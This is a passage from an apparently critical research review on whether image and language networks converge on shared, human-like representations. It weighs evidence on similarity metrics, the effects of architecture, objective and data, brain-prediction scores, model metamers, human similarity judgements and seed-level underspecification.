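The formula guarantees the fall unless the lengths match exactly. The important result is that the trend with size also became flatter as the test became stricter, at both scales. You and colleagues found the same when they replaced distances with cosine similarities, when they measured distance with a different geometry, and when they compared video networks with language models. They conclude that the main divide is between links and distances, and that the divide between local and global is minor. The scales differed clearly only at the strictest settings. With τ at 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still above chance locally and 40.2% globally.

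However, the spanning tree is not global enough to support this argument. It always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link connecting the item to any other. At most two items can share such a link, so at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links join an item to its nearest neighbour. More than half of the "global" score therefore depends on the most local relation possible, and one would expect the two scores to be closely correlated. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

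### What remains of the hypothesis

All three papers accept that image and text networks are much more similar than expected by chance, and that among the older language models, the more capable ones are more similar to image networks when similarity is measured by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024. None of the papers finds that networks are converging on one complete representation. They disagree about what the networks share and whether the overlap is still growing.

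Koepke et al. object convincingly to calling the shared part local, because agreement nearly disappears when they test larger collections. Gröger et al. varied the number of neighbours, but only upwards, from 10 to 100, which makes the test even coarser. You et al. used the same 1,024 items, so their results don't answer the objection either. Spanning trees consist largely of nearest-neighbour links, so their overlap would probably also nearly disappear in a collection of millions.

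But coarseness can't explain everything. Koepke and colleagues suggest that neighbour agreement and global agreement both measure the same coarse overlap. If so, it is puzzling that neighbour agreement kept its trend after calibration while global agreement lost most of its trend.

The distinction that You et al. draw between links and distances explains this better, and some of Koepke's results support it more strongly than the spanning tree does. RSA is as global as CKA because it covers every pair of items, but Koepke's team used a version that compares only the order of the distances. Among the 19 original language models, calibrated RSA still rose with ability. The correlation was about 0.78 when they measured ability by sentence endings and 0.83 when they measured it by predicting Wikipedia text, compared with only about 0.46 and 0.56 for calibrated CKA. A global measure can therefore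 keep the trend after calibration if it doesn't depend on the exact sizes of the distances.

The two accounts are compatible. As the older language models improved, their broad groupings of items and their rankings of which pairs are more alike became more similar to those of image networks. There is little evidence that agreement increased in the same way on exact distances or on the closest matches among millions of items, or that the coarse agreement is still growing. Gröger's and You's teams tested only 12 language models, from three older families, so their results don't conflict with the levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues report.

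The reason for the remaining gap is less clear. Huh and colleagues' weaker version of the hypothesis allows for a gap where captions leave information out. Koepke and colleagues argue that missing information isn't the main problem, because agreement stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. They think the two kinds of network organise the same things differently. They borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, which means the perceptual world of a particular kind of animal, such as a bat's world of echoes.

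But the extra words may not have added the details that image networks rely on. A thousand words about a dog in a garden can still leave out the curve of its back or the texture of the grass. Language models agree closely about such a caption because they all read the same words, so their agreement doesn't show that the caption contains everything in the picture. Koepke and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which one system describes a picture and another tries to rebuild it from the description. If the rebuilt picture lost nothing, missing information could no longer explain the gap.

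## Is it shared architecture, objective or data that makes networks alike?

If AI models reached similar representations by separate routes, the similarity suggests that other minds would develop them too. But it may only show what a particular architecture, objective or dataset produces, if developers used the same one for all the models. Biologists face a similar question when they find the same kind of eye in two animals, which may have evolved it separately or inherited it from a common ancestor.

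Models that researchers can download share many ingredients. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, all of them transformers. Of the 14 smaller models, four are Qwen, three are Gemma, and two, Nemotron-8B and Llama 3.2, belong to the same family. In ten of the 91 possible pairs, therefore, both models come from the same family.

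It is harder to establish how much the leading commercial models share. Most are transformers, and Pope pointed out that much of the available training text comes from Common Crawl. But companies rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders can't measure how much of it overlaps or how much came from other companies' models. A model trained to imitate another's answers will resemble it for that reason alone, and a model built from another's weights can also inherit its traits.

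If trained networks all share an architecture, objective or training data, comparing more of them won't show whether that shared factor makes them alike. Researchers have to vary these factors and see whether the similarity changes.

### Changing the architecture

A transformer can use attention to access any earlier token in its input, while Mamba, a newer architecture, compresses all earlier input into a hidden state of fixed size. If architecture largely determines what a network learns, these two should learn quite different things.

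*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mamba model with about 130 million weights and the transformer Pythia-160M. Both had learned to predict the next token in the same collection of text, using the same tokenizer. The team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens of other text through them. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature with the most strongly correlated activations.

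They also made the check that Paulo and Belrose's results call for, by measuring how well autoencoders agree when the architecture stays the same.

| Pythia's features compared with features from | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. The true effect of architecture may be a little larger. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches in Mamba, and the best match from a larger set tends to be closer by chance.

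Simple features also tended to match more closely than complex ones, which the average doesn't show. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but most of these features respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a digit. Features that respond to a broader theme mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Some of those pairs seem to share a theme and differ only in which examples activate them most strongly.

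Wang and colleagues also looked at how the models continue a repeated pattern. Both use a similar sequence of steps, but Mamba, unlike the transformer, often stores information about a token one position late, when it processes the next token. So the two architectures can have similar features and a similar overall method but differ in the details.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) likewise finds no systematic divergence between Mamba and a smaller Pythia model, but calls this support for universality preliminary. Both studies used models that are tiny by current standards.

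Vision researchers often compare architectures by how well each network's activations predict brain recordings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that Conwell and colleagues found in 2024 that very different architectures predict these recordings about equally well. The variety of images a network had learned from, which Conwell's team called its "visual diet", had the most consistent influence on how well it predicted them.

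 The brief account in *Only Brains Align with Brains* doesn't say how large that influence was.

Consistent with this result, *System identification of neural systems* (2023) had earlier tested ImageNet-trained networks with markedly different architectures on recordings from macaque visual cortex. Their scores differed very little in three of the four brain areas tested, with a standard deviation below 0.03. The exception was V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eye sees, where the top three models came from a family designed to imitate V1. Architecture can therefore matter when researchers build a particular property into it.

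Equal scores don't prove that the networks resemble one another, because two networks could each predict a different part of the brain's activity. Chen and Bonner (2025) tested the resemblance more directly in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examining hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or directions of variation, in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The networks shared a set of dimensions, and these were the ones that best matched human brain recordings. Keeping fewer than ten of them per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain, so the networks could still differ a lot in their other dimensions.

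### Changing the objective

Nearly all language models start by learning to predict text, but image networks have more varied objectives. Some learn from labelled photographs and others, like CLIP, from images paired with captions. Self-supervised networks, such as masked autoencoders, learn from images alone.

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 image networks on 23 sets of pictures. They tested whether the pairs of networks that are more alike on everyday photographs, for example, are also more alike on pictures of flowers. For each set, they calculated the CKA of all 2,016 pairs of networks, then correlated these scores with those from every other set.

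The ranking of pairs mostly carried over, with an average correlation of 0.756. It carried over best among self-supervised networks and worst between networks trained on labels and networks trained on captions. Architecture made little difference, and size mattered less than the objective.

The networks trained on captions were the most alike. Self-supervised networks were less alike, but their ranking by similarity stayed consistent from one set of pictures to the next. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions push a network towards particular categories, which don't help it organise pictures that fall outside them.

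This study compared existing networks, so it couldn't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. The caption-trained networks were the only ones trained on the largest data sets, and none of them was trained on ImageNet. They might therefore be alike partly because of their training data.

The results also suggest that greater accuracy doesn't always make networks more alike. On datasets with one kind of subject, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, but on ImageNet many pairs of accurate networks had quite different ones. This is possibly because varied photographs contain more clues, such as the background, so there are more ways to classify them accurately.

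### Changing the data

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised image transformer, so that they could change one factor at a time. They fitted weighted sums of each network's activations to brain recordings, then correlated the predictions with recordings for new pictures.

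To test the effect of data, researchers trained three networks with the same architecture on 10 million images each. One saw ordinary photographs, another saw satellite images, and the third saw microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain during training, but the one trained on ordinary photographs became the most similar. This was true even for V1, which responds to simple features such as edges that one might expect a network to learn equally well from any kind of picture.

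Model size had a smaller effect. Increasing it from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the average correlation from 0.096 to 0.107. The effect may not be consistent, because the paper reports a correlation of only 0.09 for a model with 7 billion weights.

These are the cleanest experiments on the effect of image type, but they cover only one family of networks. They measure similarity to the brain, so they don't directly show how similar the satellite and cell networks were to each other.

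Data can also differ in how noisy they are. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. In their simplest case, the correct answer is a weighted sum of d input numbers, and the training answers also contain random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio S is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise. If each network is a two-layer linear one and learns from n examples, and α stands for n/d, the correlation between what the two learn is

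ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) when α is above 1, and

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) when α is below 1.

With 200 input numbers and an S of 5, the correlation is 0.42 for 140 examples, falls to zero for 200, and rises to 0.83 for 400. Noisier data lower the correlation: with an S of 1, it is 0.50 for 400 examples.

The dip comes where the network has just enough freedom to fit every training example exactly. To do so, it must also fit the noise, which can change its weights enormously. The noise differs between the two networks, so their weights change in different ways.

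The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, but simulation results matched it. Umar and Laio found a similar pattern in ReLU networks and in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a similarity measure based on close neighbours. The image networks became less alike as more training labels were randomised, and similarity again dipped near the point where the networks could only just fit the training set.

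When the linear networks had plenty of examples, those trained on clean data were more alike than those trained on noisy data, even though both made about equally large errors on new inputs. This suggests another possible explanation for the trend that Huh and colleagues found. If better models also tend to have cleaner or more plentiful data, the data alone might make them more alike. The experiments used small networks, so this explanation still needs testing.

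### Are networks more alike before they learn anything?

Untrained networks have an architecture but have learned nothing from data, so comparing them shows how much similarity the architecture produces by itself. Usama and Chang gave 14 language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between the trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights.

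Usama and Chang conclude that learning makes models less similar, and that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and patterns in the data. If so, similarity between trained models would be poor evidence that they share a model of reality.

Raw CKA scores can't support this conclusion alone, because chance inflates them when layers are wide. With 800 inputs and 3,000 units per layer, a plausible width for these models, unrelated random activations would score about 0.79. The chance score for real activations is lower, but training can change it, so chance may inflate the trained and untrained scores by different amounts. The study has no calibrated scores to correct for this.

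The few large directions that dominate CKA may also not be the most important ones, according to *Representation Biases*, because networks tend to represent some features much more strongly than others. Two trained models could therefore get a low score because they differ in a few strong features, even if they share many weak ones.

The nearest-neighbour results are more convincing than the CKA results, because width doesn't inflate them. Untrained models shared 59.2% of their nearest neighbours and trained models shared 43.5%, compared with about 1% by chance. So the untrained models were probably more alike than the trained ones on these problems, even if the size of the CKA gap is unreliable.

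This still doesn't show that the similarity between trained models is left over from before training. Random weights tend to preserve some of the structure of the input, so two untrained networks may be similar because both place prompts that share many words close together. Training could replace that similarity with one based on meaning. Comparing trained models with untrained ones could test this. If the similarity is left over, a trained model should resemble an untrained one about as much as it resembles another trained one.

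Comparisons with the brain show that training can either increase or reduce whatever similarity a network's architecture provides. *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) found that an untrained image network was better than a trained one at predicting activity in V1, but worse at predicting activity in a later area involved in recognising objects. In the DINOv3 experiments, the average correlation with brain activity rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards.

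### Agreement on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang also found that the trained models were more alike on hard problems. CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they added two models with 70 and 72 billion weights. This difference between hard and easy problems fits poorly with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, under which one would expect models to agree most where they represent the world correctly.

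The difference in the number of problems (201 and 224) explains little of the gap. With layers of 3,000 units, the formula for chance CKA gives a difference of only 0.007 between sets of these sizes. Comparing nearest neighbours also gave a gap in the same direction (0.645 against 0.584).

The mixture of subjects is a more serious concern. Models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 in science, 0.084 for popular misconceptions and only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics they were less alike on hard problems, by 0.122. The plain average of these four gaps is about 0.02, less than a third of the gap when all the problems are pooled. Part of the overall result may therefore reflect which subjects the hard and easy problems came from.

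Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, so models that succeed must work similarly. For the other subjects, they propose that hard problems make models spread their attention more evenly over the prompt, which leaves less room for differences between models. They found that attention was more evenly spread on harder problems, but this is only a correlation, and they came up with the explanation for mathematics after seeing the result.

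The scores are also hard to reconcile. The trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 problems, well below their scores on both the hard and the easy ones. Smaller sets of problems can raise CKA, and scores varied widely between layers, from 0.875 in layers before a model's answer could be detected to 0.274 in those after it. Comparing scores from different parts of the study is therefore risky. The finding about hard problems is best limited to science questions and popular misconceptions, and without calibrated scores it is only weak evidence against convergence.

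### Changing how the network is found

Nearly all the networks in these comparisons learned by gradient descent on a fixed objective. If that procedure makes networks alike, comparing them with one another would not show it.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found an alternative in Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures with no overall target. A small network produced each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more that interested them as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks to make the next generation. It could add units and connections as well as change weights.

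One line of descent led to a network that generates a picture of a skull. The researchers rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical, so the networks behave alike at every pixel.

The two networks are very different inside. Each hidden unit has an activation for every pixel, so its activations can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from the early layers on, and separate units handle features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units form an irregular patchwork, with no clear symmetry until the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas changing one in the trained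 network distorts the picture.

The disorder in the trained network remained when the researchers looked at its activations along other directions and when they changed many weights at once. They checked this because the network might have contained the same tidy features in a rotated form, which would make this difference superficial. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder pictures.

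Braun's elephant had already shown that one function can have very different representations, but someone constructed that solution. Both skull networks came from procedures that people have actually used to find networks, so they show that which networks can be reached depends on the search method, even when the architecture and final behaviour are the same.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the search made the difference. Picbreeder had no fixed target, built its networks up gradually and relied on human choices. People may have preferred to breed from pictures that changed in sensible ways, which would favour tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone, and they expect evolution aimed at a single target to often produce the same disorder.

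A network that draws one skull is also very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3's ability to add depended on the kind of object it was counting, as if it had learned addition in separate pieces. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models, but argue that a model could behave well and still be fragmented in the same way.

### What each ingredient contributes

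| Ingredient | Effect of changing it | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Slightly fewer close matches between features than after a change of seed | Small language models with the same data and objective |
| Objective | Changes how alike image networks are, and whether their similarities carry over to other pictures | Objective and data varied together |
| Kind of data | Ordinary photographs make image networks more brain-like than satellite or cell images do | One family of networks, compared only with brains |
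| Noise and amount of data | Less noise makes networks more alike, while more data can first reduce similarity and then increase it | Small networks |
| Size | Larger image networks are slightly more brain-like | One family of networks |
| Search procedure | The same picture can come from very different internal representations | Tiny networks, with several parts of the search changed at once |

The evidence suggests that data and objective do more to make networks alike than the choice between today's main architectures. The studies don't support a proper ranking, because they used different networks and measured different kinds of similarity. The search procedure is the least studied factor, and also the one that existing models share most completely.

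## How close do trained networks come to human perception and thought?

All humans fit into one tiny dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. Trained networks could all resemble one another and still lie far from that dot, so comparing them with each other can't show how human they are. Researchers have also compared networks with human brains and human judgements, and a network can do well on one of these comparisons and very badly on another.

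### Predicting brain activity

To find out how well a network predicts a brain, researchers show the same pictures to both. A scanner records the response of each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and the researchers record the network's activations in one layer. If yᵢ is a voxel's response to picture i and xᵢ is the network's list of activations, they choose the weights w that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ².

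The first term penalises errors and the second penalises large weights. This method is called ridge regression. The researchers then use the weights to predict the voxel's responses to new pictures, and the score is the share of the variation in those responses that the predictions explain. They usually report the layer that predicts best.

The new pictures are essential because, as with CCA, a layer with more units than there are pictures can match even random responses perfectly if nothing penalises large weights.

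Even with new pictures, regression can pick out the part of a network that resembles the brain and ignore the rest. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to texture, with a variance of 100, and an unrelated unit that responds to shape, with a variance of 1. Regression can perfectly predict a voxel that responds only to shape by giving the texture unit a weight of zero. But the CKA between the layer and the voxel is only about 0.01, because nearly all the variation in the layer comes from texture. The high regression score shows that the network contains the voxel's information, but not that the network is organised like the brain.

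This flexibility may help explain why very different architectures get such similar brain-prediction scores. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) notes that the scores are especially close when researchers allow a flexible fit. It adds that the scores rarely reach the noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the variability of the recordings, so the networks fail to capture something that people's brains have in common.

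Even so, the networks that best predict brain activity seem to have the most in common with other networks. Hosseini and colleagues cite this result from a 2024 study by some of the same researchers. It fits Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions networks share match brain recordings best.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined what the shared part contains. They showed 162 image networks 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and measured how similarly each network represented every pair of photographs. They then broke each network's table of similarities into 50 dimensions and gave every photograph a score of zero or more on each. Animals might score high on one dimension, and anything with a certain texture on another.

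To measure how universal a dimension is, the team paired each network's dimensions one-to-one with those of every other network and averaged the agreement, corrected for chance. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single network typically gave 0.84.

Online participants then looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each dimension in a sample. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped photographs by the kind of object, sometimes together with appearance. Participants could not make sense of 4% of the most universal dimensions, compared with 78% of the least universal. Networks with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting human similarity judgements and activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects.

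Mahner and colleagues found, however, that the other dimensions contribute about as much to a network's table of similarities as the universal ones do. A network can therefore share human-like categories with other networks even though people cannot interpret much of its representation.

### Pictures that a network can't tell apart

A brain-prediction score also doesn't show what a network ignores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same response in a system. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light because both affect the eye's colour receptors in the same way. In the small network with hidden units A and B, the inputs −5 and −1 are metamers because both give activations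 of (0, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them.

The team made metamers of photographs as follows:

1. Give the network a photograph and record its activations, A, at one stage.
2. Give it an image of random noise and record the activations, A′, at the same stage.
3. Change the pixels of the noise slightly to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, keeping the network's weights fixed.
4. Repeat this 24,000 times.
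5. Keep the result only if its activations match the photograph's more closely than chance would explain, judged against a million random pairs of images, and if the network puts both in the same category.

If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should be able to recognise its metamers. Online participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or knife. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised 88.8% of natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well.

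Metamers from the early stages of most networks looked like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the latest stages. Many of these late-stage images look like static, and participants' wrong answers had no reliable pattern. The networks still classified the metamers as successfully as they classified the photographs.

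The same thing happened with sound. Participants listened to two-second clips and picked the word spoken in the middle from a list of 793. People had recognised the word in 86.3% of natural clips in the laboratory, but recognition fell sharply for metamers from the late stages of two speech networks. These metamers mostly sounded like noise.

Feather and colleagues tested several explanations. Networks that learned without labels had the same problem, as did networks trained on much larger collections of images. Image networks tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, but training them to rely less on texture made no difference. Adversarial training helped. Developers repeatedly find tiny changes to an image that would make the network misclassify it, then train the network to classify the changed image correctly. People recognised more of the metamers from networks trained this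 way, but metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network tested.

Brain-prediction scores were little help in predicting this. Three of the first five image networks ranked first, second and fourth on a standard brain-prediction benchmark. Across 26 image networks, the scores had no statistically significant correlation with how well people recognised the metamers, once the team corrected for testing several brain areas. A network can therefore score highly and still respond to static in the same way as to a photograph of a bear.

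Other networks usually couldn't recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers either. Across networks and stages, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were largely the ones that were hard for other networks. The test therefore mostly detects features peculiar to each network, and doesn't show that networks in general share a non-human way of seeing.

People might have peculiarities of their own, but nobody can test this in the same way, because making a metamer requires access to every activation in the system. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and some changes to architecture greatly reduced the networks' peculiarities, so a system can recognise objects without having so many. This is a fair point about networks, but it doesn't show how many peculiarities people have.

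A network can also pass the test without perceiving as people do. One that simply copied its input to its output would pass because it ignores nothing, even though it would recognise nothing. The tests covered networks trained on one kind of task, such as labelling photographs, so the results may not carry over to multimodal models, which learn from both pictures and text.

### Which object is the odd one out?

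Psychologists have a simpler way to compare people with networks, which also works on models whose activations researchers can't see. They show three objects and ask which is least like the other two. The third object affects which similarity between the other two matters. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives an example in which people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, because both are food, but might pair the milk with wine if wine replaces the table.

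The main collection of human answers, part of a project called THINGS, covers 1,854 objects. They can form 1.06 billion triplets, and researchers gathered 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). From these answers, Martin Hebart and colleagues derived 66 dimensions, such as how far an object is an animal or how red it is. Each object i has a list of scores wᵢ on these dimensions, and the predicted probability that people will pair i with j when the third object is k is

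exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ·wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ·wₖ) + exp(wⱼ·wₖ)].

Suppose there are only two dimensions, food and drink, and that a tomato scores (1.5, 0), milk and wine each score (1, 1.5), and a table scores (0, 0). The probability of pairing the tomato with the milk is 69% when the third object is the table and 13% when it is the wine.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million answers each from GPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the pictures. They derived 66 dimensions from each model's answers. They chose that number to match the human set, so the match is not evidence of similarity.

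The content of the dimensions is better evidence. GPT-3.5 and Gemini both had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport, as people do. Du and colleagues also tested how well the dimensions sort objects into 18 broad categories, where guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Sorting was 87.1% accurate with the human dimensions, 83.4% with GPT-3.5's and 78.3% with Gemini's.

Several of the human dimensions had no counterpart in either model, and most of these concerned appearance, such as white, red, tubular or spherical. The models instead had extra dimensions for narrower categories, such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. Gemini had some dimensions for colour and shape, but it apparently gave less weight than people do to particular colours and shapes when judging similarity.

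Language models have a wider gap of the same kind. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models' ratings were close to people's for features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not for sensory features, and they were furthest off for movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also found that language models diverged from people on visual dimensions of objects.

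Du's method measures a model's answers, which may not match how its activations are arranged. Researchers can also infer a model's choice from its activations, by pairing the two objects with the most similar representations. Du and colleagues found that for the multimodal model Qwen2-VL, similarities based on its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, compared with 0.42 for similarities based on its activations. For the language model Llama 3.1, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A multimodal model may therefore answer in a more human way than its representations would suggest.

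### Newer models and training on human judgements

In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) tested multimodal models newer than GPT-3.5 and the first Gemini models on human choices from THINGS. People disagree with one another about many triplets. Hebart's team measured this disagreement by collecting 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, as *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes. E and colleagues use a noise ceiling of 68.7%, which is the share of individual answers that a perfect model of human choices would match. Guessing would match 33.3%.

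| Model | Immediate answer | After written reasoning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion weights | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | – | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | – | 55.8% | 57.3% |

When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they covered between 54% and 66% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. Without written reasoning, the largest Qwen3-VL covered only 11%. Larger or newer models were not reliably more human-like. For example, Qwen2.5-VL is older than Qwen3-VL but agreed with people more often. The team tested the last two models on a smaller set of triplets. All of these are mid-sized models that anyone can download, so the leading commercial systems might do better.

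For the fine-tuning, the team found which of the 66 human dimensions mattered most to each choice by deleting the dimensions one at a time and seeing which deletion changed the predicted probabilities most. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and the multimodal models learned to produce the explanation before the answer. After fine-tuning, the best model reached 73% of the distance from guessing to the ceiling. Merely telling the smallest Qwen3-VL which dimension mattered lowered its agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%.

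The explanations in E and colleagues' study come from a statistical model of people's choices, put into words by a language model. Nobody asked the participants for their reasons, so E and colleagues go too far when they argue that their models learn why people choose as they do, not just what they choose. They also report that the fine-tuned models' activations became more like human brain activity. But before drawing the brain maps, they replaced every decrease in similarity with a value near zero, so the maps can't show where the models became less like the brain. They say these decreases were negligible.

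Fine-tuning can also change how a network organises its categories. People sort objects at several levels, so a spaniel is both a dog and an animal. A network could group spaniels with other dogs but fail to group dogs with other animals, placing them no closer to fish than to sofas. In a 2025 project called AligNet, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained image networks on similarity judgements from THINGS, and E and colleagues say the project gave the networks human-like hierarchies of concepts.

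Muttenthaler's team had earlier found that a network's size and architecture have almost no effect on its agreement with human judgements, while its training data and objective matter much more. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports, for example, that image networks trained to predict a language model's representations matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained to name categories. Developers can therefore bring networks closer to people by changing the training data or objective, although fine-tuning on the judgements themselves still left a gap in E's experiments.

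### Are the differences just errors?

Bosch and colleagues argue that a system's representations depend on what it senses, does and needs, so two systems can differ without either being wrong. They contrast this with a view in which all capable systems converge on one accurate picture of the world and each departs from it only through its own errors. They call that view the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see, and a larger brain wouldn't make it see as people do.

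The metamers fit the Anna Karenina scenario better than Bosch's account, because each network's peculiarities are mostly its own and better training reduces them. Other differences from humans recur across networks, as Bosch's account predicts. For example, many image networks rely on texture, and language models from different companies are weak on the same sensory and motor features. More text may not correct that weakness, because language models have no experience of handling objects.

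Networks match people best on broad categories of everyday objects, and fairly well on which of those objects are alike. They match people less well on how much particular colours and shapes matter, and on features tied to the body. The standard image and speech networks match people worst on which changes to an input make no difference. None of these tests covers people's values.

The evidence for these similarities comes from networks trained on photographs people took and text people wrote. When Raugel and colleagues trained networks on satellite or cell images instead, the networks were less like human brains, so a mind trained on something further from human life could be much less like a human mind.

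## Do models that perform equally well behave alike?

Models with similar scores on ordinary tests can still differ greatly, as can models with similar brain-prediction scores. Even two models that differ only in their random seed can score the same on a standard test and give opposite answers on a slightly different one. Yet models from rival companies often choose the same wrong answer.

### Equal scores from different seeds

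In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer, which gives the answer.

On new examples of the same kind, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. All 100 copies got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

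The team then tested the copies on HANS, which is designed to catch models that rely on superficial clues. For example, a model might assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. That rule fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples like this one, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Guessing would give 50%, so a copy that scores 0% is applying the wrong rule every time. The copies were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories and varied most in the sixth, where the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

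D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from failures caused by the data. For instance, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so we would expect every run to learn them. By contrast, each run of an underspecified procedure can learn a different shortcut.

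To test for this, D'Amour's team retrained networks with new seeds and checked whether their scores varied more on unusual inputs. Across 50 copies of an image network called ResNet-50, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. In another experiment, two classifiers for eye disease had confidence levels that matched their accuracy about equally well on images from the four types of camera used in training, but the classifiers differed clearly on this measure for images from a fifth type.

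The team also pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the correlation between each model's judgements and people's was between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Both the pre-training seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to the variation.

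*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) describes similar findings by Sellam and colleagues, who varied the pre-training seed and found that models made different predictions on individual examples, especially on data unlike the training set.

### Differences that pre-training leaves hidden

Pre-training a large language model many times is expensive, so Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied an artificial world of 5,175 cities. They trained 278 copies of a small transformer, differing only in seed, on facts such as the distance between two cities, but never gave them the coordinates. They then fine-tuned each copy to calculate the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The main test mixed cities from both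 groups.

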